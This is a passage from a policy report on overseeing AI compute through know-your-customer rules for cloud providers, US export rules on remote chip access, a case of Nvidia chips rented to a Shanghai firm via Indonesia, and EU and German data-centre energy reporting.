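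The proposal also had a large gap because it did not count US providers' foreign subsidiaries as US providers. BIS proposed this exclusion after several commenters objected to covering them. The rule would therefore not have required an American cloud company to check a Chinese customer it served through a subsidiary in Singapore, using machines the subsidiary owned there.

#### Reports of foreign training runs

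Providers would have routinely sent BIS customer information only about large training runs. A provider would have had 15 days to report a transaction that could allow a foreign person to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have given the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of accelerator. No landlord could report that much about a tenant, and BIS would have learned about frontier training directly. But the reports would not have covered American developers, which train many of the world's most capable models.

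BIS had not settled which AI models the rule would cover. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* explains that BIS would have set the technical conditions in later Federal Register notices. Until then, the executive order set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training, on a cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

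Even a provider that rents out bare-metal servers would have had to report a training run if it had "knowledge" of one. BIS defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability of such a run and willful avoidance of the facts. Suppose a foreign company rented 40,000 accelerators like those at Abilene for three months. On the earlier assumptions, it could pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days. The provider would know the number of chips and the length of the contract from its invoices, so it would have difficulty claiming that it didn't know about the run. With a smaller cluster or a vaguer contract, the provider might not know. BIS asked for suggestions of warning signs that would create a presumption of training.

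#### Objections

BIS had received 21 comments on a preliminary notice in 2021. Some commenters thought that identity checks would be useless because skilled hackers would evade them. That objection is less convincing for frontier training, because a hacker needs only a few servers and can abandon them within hours, while an AI developer needs thousands of accelerators for weeks, and few companies can supply them. Providers usually negotiate such contracts individually and have good reason to check that the customer can pay.

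Other commenters warned that the restrictions BIS sought the power to impose on suspicious accounts would drive business to foreign providers. That objection may be stronger for AI than for ordinary hosting, because a single AI customer can be worth tens of millions of dollars, enough to justify building a cluster in another country.

### Whether bare metal, wholesale leases and colocation count as IaaS

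The proposal applied to infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which BIS defined as any product that supplies "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and lets the customer run software of its choice. BIS added that the customer typically "does not manage or control most of the underlying hardware". The table applies this definition to the main ways of hosting AI computers.

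| Arrangement | IaaS? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Managed cloud | Yes | The provider rents out virtual machines on hardware it controls |
| Bare metal | Yes | The definition expressly includes it |
| Retail colocation, tenant owns the servers | No | The landlord supplies space, power and cooling, and the tenant controls the hardware |
| Wholesale lease, tenant owns the servers | No | The same, for a hall or a whole building |
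| Landlord that also rents out its own servers | Yes, for those servers | The tenant is renting computing as well as space |
| Finance company that leases chips to a developer | Probably not, if the developer runs them itself | The developer controls the hardware |

Supplying tenants with internet connections would not bring a landlord under the definition, despite the word "networks," because the definition also required that the customer be able to run software on what is supplied, and nobody can run software on a network connection alone. Bureau of Industry and Security commentary in the proposal also describes a customer who pays a third party for access to hardware that the customer doesn't manage, whereas a colocation tenant manages its own servers.

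In other respects the definition was very broad. It included free trials and services such as content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers, and it had no minimum size. A company renting one small server to a student in Canada would have had to verify the student's identity, while a landlord leasing 100 megawatts to a Chinese company that brought its own accelerators would have had no duty at all. (Export rules would probably have stopped that company from obtaining advanced accelerators, but the landlord would not have had to check.)

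At Abilene, the rule would have covered Oracle but not Crusoe. Oracle would have collected OpenAI's address and payment details, which it surely has already. Because OpenAI is an American company, Oracle would have had to verify its identity only if it had a foreign beneficial owner. Oracle also would not have had to report OpenAI's training runs, so BIS would have learned nothing about the campus from the rule.

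### Two proposals that reached further

In October 2023, three months before the BIS proposal, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for customer checks aimed specifically at AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to set a computing threshold and adjust it over time, so that it would cover frontier training but exclude most customers. Providers would check customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

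Egan and Heim argued that controls on cloud access could be more precise than controls on chip sales. A seller has little influence over a chip after shipping it, but a cloud provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and end access at any time. They also saw that customers might switch to providers abroad, and recommended that the United States persuade other countries to adopt similar checks. A provider in Indonesia, for example, would have had to check its customers only if Indonesia had adopted them.

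California's Senate Bill 1047, best known for its safety requirements for AI developers, would also have required anyone who "operates a computing cluster" to check their customers. The requirement would have applied to clusters capable of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The duty applied when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, which generally meant more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. The operator would have had to:

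- identify the customer and its business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the computers the customer was using.

This clause covered American customers as well as foreign ones. If it had applied to Abilene, Oracle would have had to record that OpenAI intended to train a very large model there. It is unclear how far California could have enforced the clause in Texas. The bill did not define "operates", but the clause was evidently written for cloud providers, because a landlord with no access to its tenants' machines could not assess a training run, or shut down individual computers without cutting the power to a whole room.

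Like other record-keeping rules, the clause would not have revealed unknown clusters. Newsom objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, not to its customer checks. But Senate Bill 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, has no customer-check clause.

### Where the federal rules stand

BIS does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the January 2024 proposal. According to a notice from the Trump administration (2025), the president revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports. Executive Order 13984, the basis for the identity checks, is still in force, and a March notice in the Federal Register (2026) listed it among the government's measures against foreign hacking. BIS could therefore probably finish the rule's customer identification requirements, but it would need another legal basis for the reports on AI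 training.

#### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a different approach, regulating the rental of chips in the same way as their export. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the government its main powers over exports, does not explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The bill would add remote access, which its official summary defines as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection (CongressDocket, *Remote Access Security Act*).

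The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate referred it to its banking committee the next day, and it had not advanced further by June.

The act would leave BIS to decide whom to license and what to ask them. A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). Voluntary reporting may help a provider that discovers it has been deceived, but a provider that knows who its customer is and wants to keep that customer is unlikely to report.

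#### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule on remote access without waiting for Congress, and the rule took effect on November 19, 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that, unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of BIS.

The rule can require a license when a company ships chips or when their use changes, rather than simply declaring that renting out a chip is an export. An exporter needs the license to ship the chips if it knows that a data center will use them to serve large customers from China or another arms-embargoed country. If a data center takes on such a customer later, BIS requires a license from "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". Morrison Foerster explains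 that BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, even if the company that holds them had no part in the original sale.

Data centers that already had Chinese customers above the threshold of 12 million TPP have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster think some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements can be contested. BIS would have a clearer basis for its controls if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act.

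The word "operator" in the rule could worry colocation landlords. If the term includes a company that only runs the building, a landlord in Malaysia might need to know who rents its tenants' chips. BIS probably had in mind the company that runs the computers, since a landlord doesn't transfer any chips when its tenant finds a new customer. A cautious landlord could still write leases that make tenants responsible for obtaining any license.

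The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This gives a Chinese customer a reason to describe its work as a recommender system, and a provider of bare-metal servers can't easily check whether that's true. An operator with suitable measurements might be able to distinguish training from other work, but recommender systems also need training.

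Exporters that use the exemption for American companies in the five high-risk countries must file their reports every month, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). That is more often than the twice-yearly customer reports in BIS's earlier program for data centers abroad.

For chips sent to China itself, BIS's January 2026 policy (Federal Register, 2026) also requires the recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorized remote users. The US government therefore relies on Chinese buyers to screen their own customers, and it has little ability to check whether they do.

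### The chips in Jakarta

The Wall Street Journal traced 32 server racks from Nvidia to INF Tech. Tom's Hardware and PC Gamer outline its investigation.

1. **Nvidia to Aivres.** Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server manufacturer in Silicon Valley. The Chinese company Inspur owns a third of Aivres' parent. The US government put Inspur on its trade blacklist in 2023 over claims that it had worked on supercomputers for the Chinese military.
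2. **Aivres to Indosat.** Aivres sold the racks for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company.
3. **Indosat to INF Tech.** Indosat bought the racks after it had already secured its customer in Shanghai, according to the Journal's sources. INF Tech develops AI for finance and health care.

Each rack holds 72 of Nvidia's GB200-generation accelerators, so 32 racks hold 2,304. PC Gamer says the chips reached China, but Tom's Hardware says a company in Jakarta operated them. INF Tech could use them from Shanghai over a network without importing them.

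#### Why it was legal

Lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's sale to Aivres took place inside the United States, so it needed no export license. Inspur's minority stake in Aivres' parent did not make Aivres a Chinese company.

Aivres then exported the racks to Indonesia, which was not on the list of destinations for which advanced chips needed a license. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required one, but the Commerce Department never enforced it.

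INF Tech's use of the chips was legal because export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. BIS took this position in a 2009 opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center could therefore rent a Chinese company chips that no one could ship to that company without a license. There were exceptions, for example if a supplier knew that the customer was training models for a foreign military intelligence service. Tom's Hardware raises the concern that blacklisted companies might gain access to Nvidia's chips in the same way.

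#### How much AI training the chips could do

The cluster was small for frontier training. On the assumptions used earlier for Abilene, 2,304 accelerators need about 4.7 megawatts and have a peak speed of 5.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second with 16-bit numbers. That speed is about a seventeenth of the threshold in BIS's proposed cluster rule and in SB 1047. With 8-bit numbers, the peak speed would be about a ninth of the threshold. Even at the 8-bit speed, with 40% of the peak going to useful arithmetic, INF Tech would have needed about eight months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

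But 2,304 of these accelerators amount to about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the limit for Chinese customers in the November 2026 rule. About 300 of them would reach that limit. BIS chose a much lower threshold in this rule because it wants to keep Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced computing, whether or not they are training frontier models.

#### What each duty would have exposed

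The table shows how each duty would have applied to the Jakarta case if it had been in force when Aivres sold the racks. The last two rows assume that Indosat rented space from a landlord and that Indonesia required tenant reports.

| Duty | Sale to Indosat | INF Tech as the user | What INF Tech ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 cloud rule | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| SB 1047's cluster clause | Missed | Missed | Missed |
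| November 2026 rule | Exposed by Aivres' license application | Exposed, if Aivres or Indosat applied truthfully | Only if BIS asked |
| Tenant report by the landlord | Missed, but names Indosat and its megawatts | Missed | Missed |
| Tenant report by Indosat, as owner of the chips | Missed | Exposed, with the number of accelerators | Missed |

The rule proposed in January 2024 would not have covered this arrangement. Aivres sold servers instead of renting out computing, so it was not an IaaS provider. Indosat did rent out computing, but it was not American, and according to a law firm's reading published on JD Supra, the proposal did not, on its face, apply to non-US providers. Indosat was not a foreign reseller either, because it owned the machines and had no account with a US provider. The rule would have treated a nearly identical service differently if an American company had owned the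 chips. If Indosat had rented the same 2,304 accelerators from an American cloud company and resold access to INF Tech, the American company would have had to make Indosat verify INF Tech's identity.

SB 1047 would have missed the case because the cluster was too small, quite apart from whether a California law could apply in Jakarta.

The November 2026 rule suits this case much better. Aivres would now need a license to ship the racks to Indonesia, because Indosat is not an American company. If the Journal's sources are right that Indosat already had its customer, a proper check by Aivres should have identified INF Tech before the racks left the country. Indosat would also have to apply if it found the customer later. If INF Tech is still using more than about 300 of the accelerators, the 90-day deadline applies to Indosat now.

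Even this rule depends heavily on what the companies disclose. Indosat could tell Aivres that it wanted the racks for Indonesian banks, and Aivres would have no meter or customer list to check that against. INF Tech could rent through an intermediary in a third country. This would not make the arrangement legal, because the rule covers "direct or indirect access", but someone would have to discover who was behind the intermediary. None of these duties would have revealed Inspur's stake in Aivres' parent either, because they concern those who receive or rent chips, not the seller's shareholders.

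A landlord's report would have listed Indosat as a tenant using about 5 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a telecommunications company. Indosat's own report would have included INF Tech's name, possibly every quarter for the length of the contract. But that report would have gone to Indonesia's government, which had no ban on Chinese customers to enforce and might have welcomed the income from INF Tech. The US would have learned the name only if Indonesia shared its reports, or if BIS had required reports to Washington as a condition of the chip sale, as in its data center program.

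### One filing for customer checks and tenant reports

The two kinds of duty collect different facts. In the table, "customer verification" follows the January 2024 proposal, except where it names another measure.

| | Customer verification | Tenant reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | US cloud providers and, through them, their foreign resellers; not landlords | Data center operators, including landlords; cloud providers only if the rule extends to them |
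| About whom | Foreign customers of any size; in SB 1047, any customer with enough computing for a very large training run | Major tenants, domestic or foreign |
| What is collected | Identity, owners, payment and contact details; for foreign training runs, also operations, dates and type of chip | Name, allocated capacity and utilization |
| When | When a customer opens an account or its owners change; training runs within 15 days | On a regular schedule, such as every quarter |
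| Who receives it | The provider keeps customer files; BIS receives training reports. In SB 1047, the attorney general on request | The regulator |

Customer verification can establish who owns a shell company named in a tenant report. The tenant report can show whether that company rents one server or an entire building, which the basic customer verification file doesn't include.

A cloud provider could therefore use one form for both duties. For each large customer, the form would list the verified legal name, the ultimate parent and its country, the data center's address, the number and type of accelerators, and the hours rented. Indosat's form would have had a single entry for INF Tech. Providers will need most of this information anyway to comply with the November 2026 rule.

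The provider should not copy customers' payment details or internet addresses from the verification file into the form. A regulator doesn't need them to see who controls a cluster, and they are the data a thief would most like to steal. The provider should also leave out small accounts. The student in Canada might have to pass an identity check, but a sensible size threshold would keep them out of the tenant report.

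A landlord's shorter form would give the tenant's name, the megawatts reserved and the power drawn. If both forms had the same building ID number, the regulator could match them and ask why, for example, a hall with 2,304 accelerators was drawing enough power for 10,000.

#### How the same chips could be counted twice

Suppose a cloud provider owns 10,000 accelerators in a rented hall. It rents 6,000 of them to a reseller and keeps the rest for its own use. The reseller rents 5,000 to an AI developer. At the same power per chip as in Abilene, the three reports would look like this:

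| Who reports | Customer named | Capacity reported |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Cloud provider | 21 MW |
| Cloud provider | Reseller | 6,000 accelerators |
| Reseller | AI developer | 5,000 accelerators |

A regulator who added up the accelerators would count 11,000 as rented out, but the hall contains only 10,000 and the cloud provider has rented out only 6,000. If the regulator also counted the landlord's 21 megawatts as 10,000 accelerators, the total would rise to 21,000.

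The simplest solution is to take the national total only from the companies that own the chips, and to use the other reports to trace who has them. The cloud provider would report all 10,000, including the 4,000 it uses itself. The reseller would report that it rents 6,000 from the cloud provider and rents 5,000 of those to the developer. The regulator could then see that the developer has 5,000 and the reseller has 1,000 left. If a finance company owned the chips and leased them to the cloud provider, the rule would have to specify which of them counts as the owner. Otherwise, each might report all 10,000, or assume that the other had done so.

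Short rentals can cause double counting too. If one customer rents 1,000 accelerators for the first half of a 30-day month and another rents them for the second half, adding up the customers' rentals gives 2,000. Counting accelerator-hours avoids this, because each customer used 360,000 and together they used the 720,000 that 1,000 accelerators can supply that month.

The regulator would also need to avoid the opposite mistake of treating one customer as several. If an AI developer rents 5,000 accelerators from each of three providers, those are 15,000 different chips, and the regulator should add them together. To do that, it has to know that the three customers are the same company, even if a different subsidiary signed each contract. Providers that had verified the parent company could all report it under the same identifier, such as the 20-character code that banks already use for companies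 in financial transactions.

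## Europe's data-center energy database and Germany's register

The European Union has had a steady supply of reports from data center operators since September 2024, which none of the American measures described so far has given a government. Operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report to a European database every year, whether they are colocation landlords or companies that own their machines. Because the EU collects the figures to rate how efficiently data centers use energy, operators report kilowatt-hours and floor space but don't name their customers. The scheme still offers rare evidence on how many operators comply and how landlords answer questions about machines that belong to someone else.

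### What operators report

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data-center operators to report, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. Operators report on the previous calendar year by May 15, separately for each location.

The regulation covers enterprise, colocation, and "co-hosting" data centers. In a co-hosting data center, the operator also supplies the computers, as a cloud provider does in its own building. If the Abilene campus were in Europe, Crusoe would report as a colocation operator, and its customer, Oracle, would not have to report.

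These are the fields that come closest to a tenant report:

| Field | What the operator reports | Closest item in a tenant report |
|---|---|---|
| Installed IT power demand | Total nominal power of the servers, storage and network equipment | Allocated capacity |
| Energy consumption of IT equipment | Kilowatt-hours in the year, normally metered at the backup power systems that feed the computers | Power utilization |
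| Computer room floor area | Square meters | Allocated space |
| Server capacity | Sum of the servers' benchmark scores on December 31 | Number and type of accelerators |
| Data traffic | Bandwidth provided and data carried, in and out | Network traffic |
| Owner and operator | Names and contact details | None, since the tenants' names are missing |

All of these figures are site totals. An operator doesn't report how many megawatts its customers have reserved or how much of the building is vacant.

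A regulator can still roughly estimate utilization by converting the year's energy into average power and dividing it by the installed power. This comes close to the power utilization defined earlier, but the denominator is the power of the equipment in the building instead of the power in the lease. The denominator can also differ between sites, because an operator that can't determine the installed power may report the maximum load that the building's power and cooling systems can support, as long as it says which figure it used.

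Server capacity is the only field about computing performance, and it was badly suited to AI from the start. It relies on SERT, a benchmark designed for ordinary servers. An operator without a score from the manufacturer can look one up by the part number of the server's CPU, its general-purpose processor. But accelerators do most of the computing in an AI server, so the score for a hall full of AI servers could be a poor measure of how fast they can train a model.

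The reports also arrive late. If a developer trained a model between January and March 2026, the electricity used for training would be part of an annual total that the operator files by May 2027.

### How landlords get figures from their tenants

A landlord can fill in most of the form without help, but not the fields on server and storage capacity, so the regulation gives colocation operators some flexibility there:

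- They may collect the figures from their customers, if necessary through an "anonymous internal reporting mechanism".
- They may extrapolate from equipment that accounts for at least 90% of the power demand of everything newly installed. (The duty covers, at a minimum, equipment installed after the regulation took effect in June 2024.)
- In the first two reporting rounds, they could report whatever they had and estimate what percentage of the computer room floor it covered.

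For data traffic, operators may use their own measurements or get figures from customers and telecommunications companies.

A landlord can ask a tenant for data under the regulation, but the tenant doesn't have to provide it. A landlord that wants dependable answers has to require them in the lease, and a tenant partway through a ten-year lease may have no reason to accept a new requirement. The standard tables that Uptime Institute proposed for exchanging such data would make answering easier but not compulsory.

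The anonymous option presumably exists because tenants don't want a landlord to know what they run, especially if the landlord also hosts their competitors or rents out its own servers. The landlord can add up the forms without knowing who sent each one. A tenant report, by contrast, is mainly meant to name the tenants. Anonymity gives little protection in a building with few tenants, because the landlord can guess which form came from the company that occupies most of the space.

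### How many operators have reported

*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) cites EU data showing that about 770 data centers have reported, 36% of those that should have. This implies that around 2,140 were required to report. The Commission considers only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. If the errors are spread evenly across sites, the Commission has about 29% of the required data in usable form.

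The industry had warned that the first round of reporting would be difficult. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wanted the Commission to limit it to the indicators listed in the directive. The Commission required more than those, but it let operators leave out many figures in the first round, even a site's total energy consumption, if they explained the technical reasons. The Commission's first technical report, *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, by the consultancies and research institutes AIT, Borderstep and EY, counted the valid data points for each indicator in the 2024 data.

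The gaps matter less for the scheme's own purpose than they would for AI oversight. A statistician can estimate the average efficiency of European data centers from the 770 sites that reported, allowing for the likelihood that well-run sites are more willing to report. That method doesn't help a regulator find an unknown cluster, because the database contains nothing about a cluster in one of the other 1,370 buildings.

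Very large sites may be easier to pursue, since there are few of them and national authorities can find them through building permits or satellite images. The Commission's percentage counts a 600-kilowatt server room the same as a 100-megawatt campus, so it doesn't show how much of Europe's computing capacity is missing.

### What the 2026 rules would change

On September 21, 2026, the European Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which would give each data center a public label like those on refrigerators. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU had two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The first labels should appear in 2027. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*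 (2026) reports that the Commission plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) has called such standards premature.

Two drafts from earlier in 2026 show what the Commission was considering, although it may have made changes before September. The March draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), would let colocation operators keep reporting server and storage capacity for only part of the floor indefinitely. It would also let operators of unfinished data centers report the figures they expect to reach after two years. This could give regulators useful advance notice of large sites, but reporting before a site opens would be voluntary.

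The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026) would delete the data traffic fields, which some operators had found hard to fill in. Little would be lost, because a building's annual traffic total is only weak evidence of whether it is used to train models or to serve users.

The July draft would require operators to measure the energy consumption of computing equipment at each rack, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). A landlord knows which tenant rents which rack, so it could then add up each tenant's consumption with little extra work. However, the landlord would still send the database only the total for the site.

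Under the March draft, the public label would give the data center's name, type, operator and region, and grade its energy and water efficiency from A to G. It would also give a size category, but the highest category covers everything above 10 megawatts, so a 12-megawatt building and a gigawatt campus would be in the same one.

### Germany's duties for landlords and tenants

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, in force since November 2023, goes further than the EU rules. It applies to data centers with a power connection of at least 300 kilowatts, rather than 500. It also imposes duties on both data center operators and "operators of information technology", who run computers in a building that may belong to someone else. Information technology operators are covered from 50 kilowatts, which includes many colocation tenants.

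Section 13 of the act requires both kinds of operator to provide information. A tenant that reports for itself must give its name, so a government could use this approach to compile a list of large tenants without asking landlords to break a confidentiality clause. The approach also directs questions about servers to the company that can answer them. But the authorities have to find and supervise many more companies, and a tenant that ignores the duty may go unnoticed unless landlords name their tenants.

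Both kinds of operator must also run an energy or environmental management system, a formal procedure for measuring and reducing consumption. The deadline was July 1, 2025, according to IEEKN (2024), a German initiative for energy-efficiency networks. From 2026, an outside body must certify the system at data centers above one megawatt and at publicly run data centers above 300 kilowatts.

#### The register

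The act also created a national register, which passes its data on to the European database. It collects much of the same information, including the owner and operator, location, installed power, electricity consumption, and use of renewable energy and waste heat. *Aufbau eines Registers für Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2025), a report for the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), describes how researchers designed a register and built a prototype. In its 2023 bill to the Bundestag, the government estimated the one-time cost of setting up the register at 200,000 euros, far less than the cost of even a modest data center.

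Germany doesn't appear to have published how many of the companies covered by the act have reported, either as data center operators or as operators of information technology. Without that number, it's impossible to say whether the duty on tenants works in practice. This is unfortunate for anyone designing a tenant report, because Germany is the only country discussed so far that has tried such a duty.

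#### Telling customers what they use

A German data center operator must also tell each customer how much energy that customer uses. Bitkom's *Energieeffizienzgesetz für Rechenzentren* (2024), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, treats this as separate from the duty to report to the register.

The most useful part of the act for a tenant report may be its requirement that landlords calculate each tenant's energy consumption every year and send the result to the tenant. The government doesn't receive these statements. Landlords already have each tenant's name and reserved megawatts in the lease, so a government that wanted tenant reports from German landlords could ask for copies of the statements with the reserved capacity added.

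#### The 2026 amendment

The German government wants to simplify the act and bring it back in line with EU law. Bitkom (2026) supports this, arguing that separate national rules undermine the single European market. Bitkom accepts that reporting should remain mandatory, and so should the use of waste heat where the benefits justify the cost. But if Germany kept only what the EU requires, it could raise the threshold to 500 kilowatts and drop the tenants' own duties.

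The current act requires operators to publish figures for individual data centers. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies the social effects of automated systems, objects that the draft amendment would add an exception for trade and business secrets. The explanatory notes describe the exception as very narrow and meant for especially sensitive data, but AlgorithmWatch points out that the draft's wording is broader. Deckwirth, Kraß and colleagues (2026), in *Wirtschaftsministerium sägt am Energieeffizienz-Gesetz*, accuse the economics ministry of doing the big technology companies' bidding.

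### One building with three tenants

Suppose a landlord near Frankfurt has a building whose power and cooling systems can support 20 megawatts of computers. Three tenants have leased all of it, and each owns and runs its own machines. One tenant, a cloud company, has most of the space and rents all its accelerators there to an AI developer.

| Tenant | Reserved power | Installed equipment | Average power drawn |
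|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 18 MW | 15 MW | 10.5 MW |
| Bank | 1.97 MW | 0.98 MW | 0.49 MW |
| Web-hosting firm | 0.03 MW | 0.02 MW | 0.01 MW |
| Total | 20 MW | 16 MW | 11 MW |

The landlord would report IT energy consumption of 96,360 megawatt-hours (11 megawatts × 8,760 hours) to the European database. If the tenants had told the landlord what equipment they installed, the landlord would also report 16 megawatts of installed power, and a regulator would calculate a utilization of 69%. If they hadn't, the landlord could report the 20 megawatts that the building can support, and the regulator would calculate 55%.

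Suppose the bank and the web-hosting firm tell the landlord their server capacity but the cloud company refuses. The cloud company's racks are dense, so they take up only 60% of the floor. The landlord would use the allowance from the first two rounds to report a server capacity that covers the other 40% of the computer room. The servers in that 40% draw less than 5% of the power and include none of the accelerators. The regulator would miss about 7,300 accelerators, assuming the same power per chip as in Abilene.

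The next table shows who has to provide what.

| Company | EU rules | German act |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Yearly report with totals for the site | The same through the German register, plus a statement to each customer of its own energy use |
| Cloud company | Nothing, though the landlord may ask it for figures | Information on its own computers |
| Bank | The same as the cloud company | Information on its own computers |
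| Web-hosting firm | The same as the cloud company | Nothing, because it is below 50 kilowatts |
| AI developer | Nothing | Probably nothing, because the cloud company runs the machines |

The landlord's three statements to its customers would show consumption of about 91,980, 4,292 and 88 megawatt-hours. A regulator with these statements could see that the cloud company was the tenant to ask about. From the total alone, it couldn't tell whether the building had one very large tenant or two hundred small ones.

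Neither set of rules would reveal the AI developer, although the German duty also covers the company that runs the computers, which the European one does not.

In a building with a single tenant, the site totals are also the tenant's totals. If a campus like Abilene filed the European report, the report would show how much electricity one company's machines used that year. The regulator would need only the tenant's name, which is often public for the largest sites.

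### Who may see the figures for a single site

The European Commission can see every report, and each member state can see the reports from its own territory. The public sees only national and EU-wide totals and averages, which the Commission publishes on an online dashboard. These include the number of sites, installed power, energy consumption and average efficiency. The Commission does not publish server capacity or data traffic, even as totals. It publishes averages for a type or size of data center only if the group has at least three sites. The regulation sets no such minimum for a country's total energy consumption, so in theory the total for a country with a single reporting site would reveal that site's consumption.

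Article 5(5) of the regulation requires the Commission and member states to keep all information about individual data centers confidential. It classifies this information as affecting the operators' commercial interests, which is a ground for refusing a request under the EU's access-to-documents law.

The directive also requires member states to make operators publish much of the same information themselves, apart from trade secrets. Some operators do, including Verizon (2026), which released a report on its data center performance in France using the fields from the EU regulation. A citizen may therefore be able to read a site's figures on the operator's website but not get them from the government. If the operator has published nothing, the citizen can't find out from the Commission whether the operator is withholding a trade secret or has never reported.

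#### The industry's case

Schmidt and Joyner found that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE had each proposed Article 5(5) in early 2024, in almost the same words as the final text, before the Commission added it. In its first draft, the Commission had promised only to publish the data in aggregate. It told the journalists that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal.

Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a blog post by English barristers, reproduces Microsoft's reasons. Microsoft argued that competitors could use a site's energy and traffic figures to see where demand was growing and where to invest. It also argued that attackers could use the site's bandwidth to work out how much traffic would overwhelm it, or pick out sites that hold government data. According to the post, Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE asked for other changes, which the Commission didn't make, and many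 others took part in the consultation.

The argument about competitors is somewhat persuasive for energy consumption, which shows how busy a site is. It is weaker for installed power, because anyone can estimate a large site's capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment. The argument about bandwidth would mostly no longer apply if the Commission deleted the traffic fields, as its March draft proposed.

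People close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that officials also feared operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. But nearly two-thirds of the eligible sites have not reported even with a guarantee of secrecy. Fines and reminders might work better than secrecy. Still, the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) describes confidentiality as one of the main difficulties with the reporting so far.

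#### The case for access

Researchers say they need figures for individual sites because national totals lack too much detail. Alex de Vries-Gao of VU Amsterdam, who estimates the environmental footprint of AI, told Schmidt and Joyner that public information was "extremely limited". Residents near a planned data center also learn little from a national average.

Ten legal scholars told the journalists that the clause could breach the EU's transparency obligations, including those under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. *Towards Planet Proof Computing* (Commins and Irion, 2025) argues that authorities should decide case by case which information deserves protection.

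Landmark Chambers cites two precedents for this view. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must weigh the public interest against the reasons for secrecy in each case, and that a general rule can't replace that weighing. The committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention later found that Slovakia had violated the convention with a rule that declared whole categories of nuclear information confidential, and Article 5(5) looks much like that rule.

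When the Commission relied on Article 5(5) to answer an access request from Papaevangelou, he replied that EU law presumes an overriding public interest in information about emissions, so commercial interests can't justify withholding it. This argument is probably strongest for fuel burned in a site's own generators. Grid electricity causes emissions elsewhere, so operators could dispute whether data on a site's consumption counts as information about emissions.

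In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause, according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*. They also asked whether the Commission had ever done a legal analysis. The March draft would make an exception only for information on the public label. Landmark Chambers' wording suggests that nobody had yet complained to the Aarhus committee, and no court appears to have ruled on the clause.

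#### What this means for tenants' names

The legal case against secrecy is weaker for a tenant report than for energy data, because a site's electricity consumption is environmental information and the name of the company that leases a hall is harder to describe that way. The EU could probably keep tenants' names confidential even if it lost the dispute over energy figures. It would be wise to keep the two in separate files, so that a successful request for one wouldn't expose the other.

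Officials could still use data that is kept confidential from the public. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable AI models, is part of the Commission, which has access to every report under the regulation. The AI Office could apparently look up which colocation sites use the most power and then ask their landlords who the tenants are. It is less certain that the office may use energy reports this way, since the Commission collected them to rate sustainability. For the same reason, the Commission probably couldn't add a field for tenants' names without a new law.

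### The US energy survey

In 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) ran a pilot survey of data centers that covered 196 companies in three regions and included questions about servers. EIA also plans a mandatory survey. Colocation landlords will have the same trouble with the server questions as in Europe unless EIA also surveys their tenants or lets landlords answer for the building alone.

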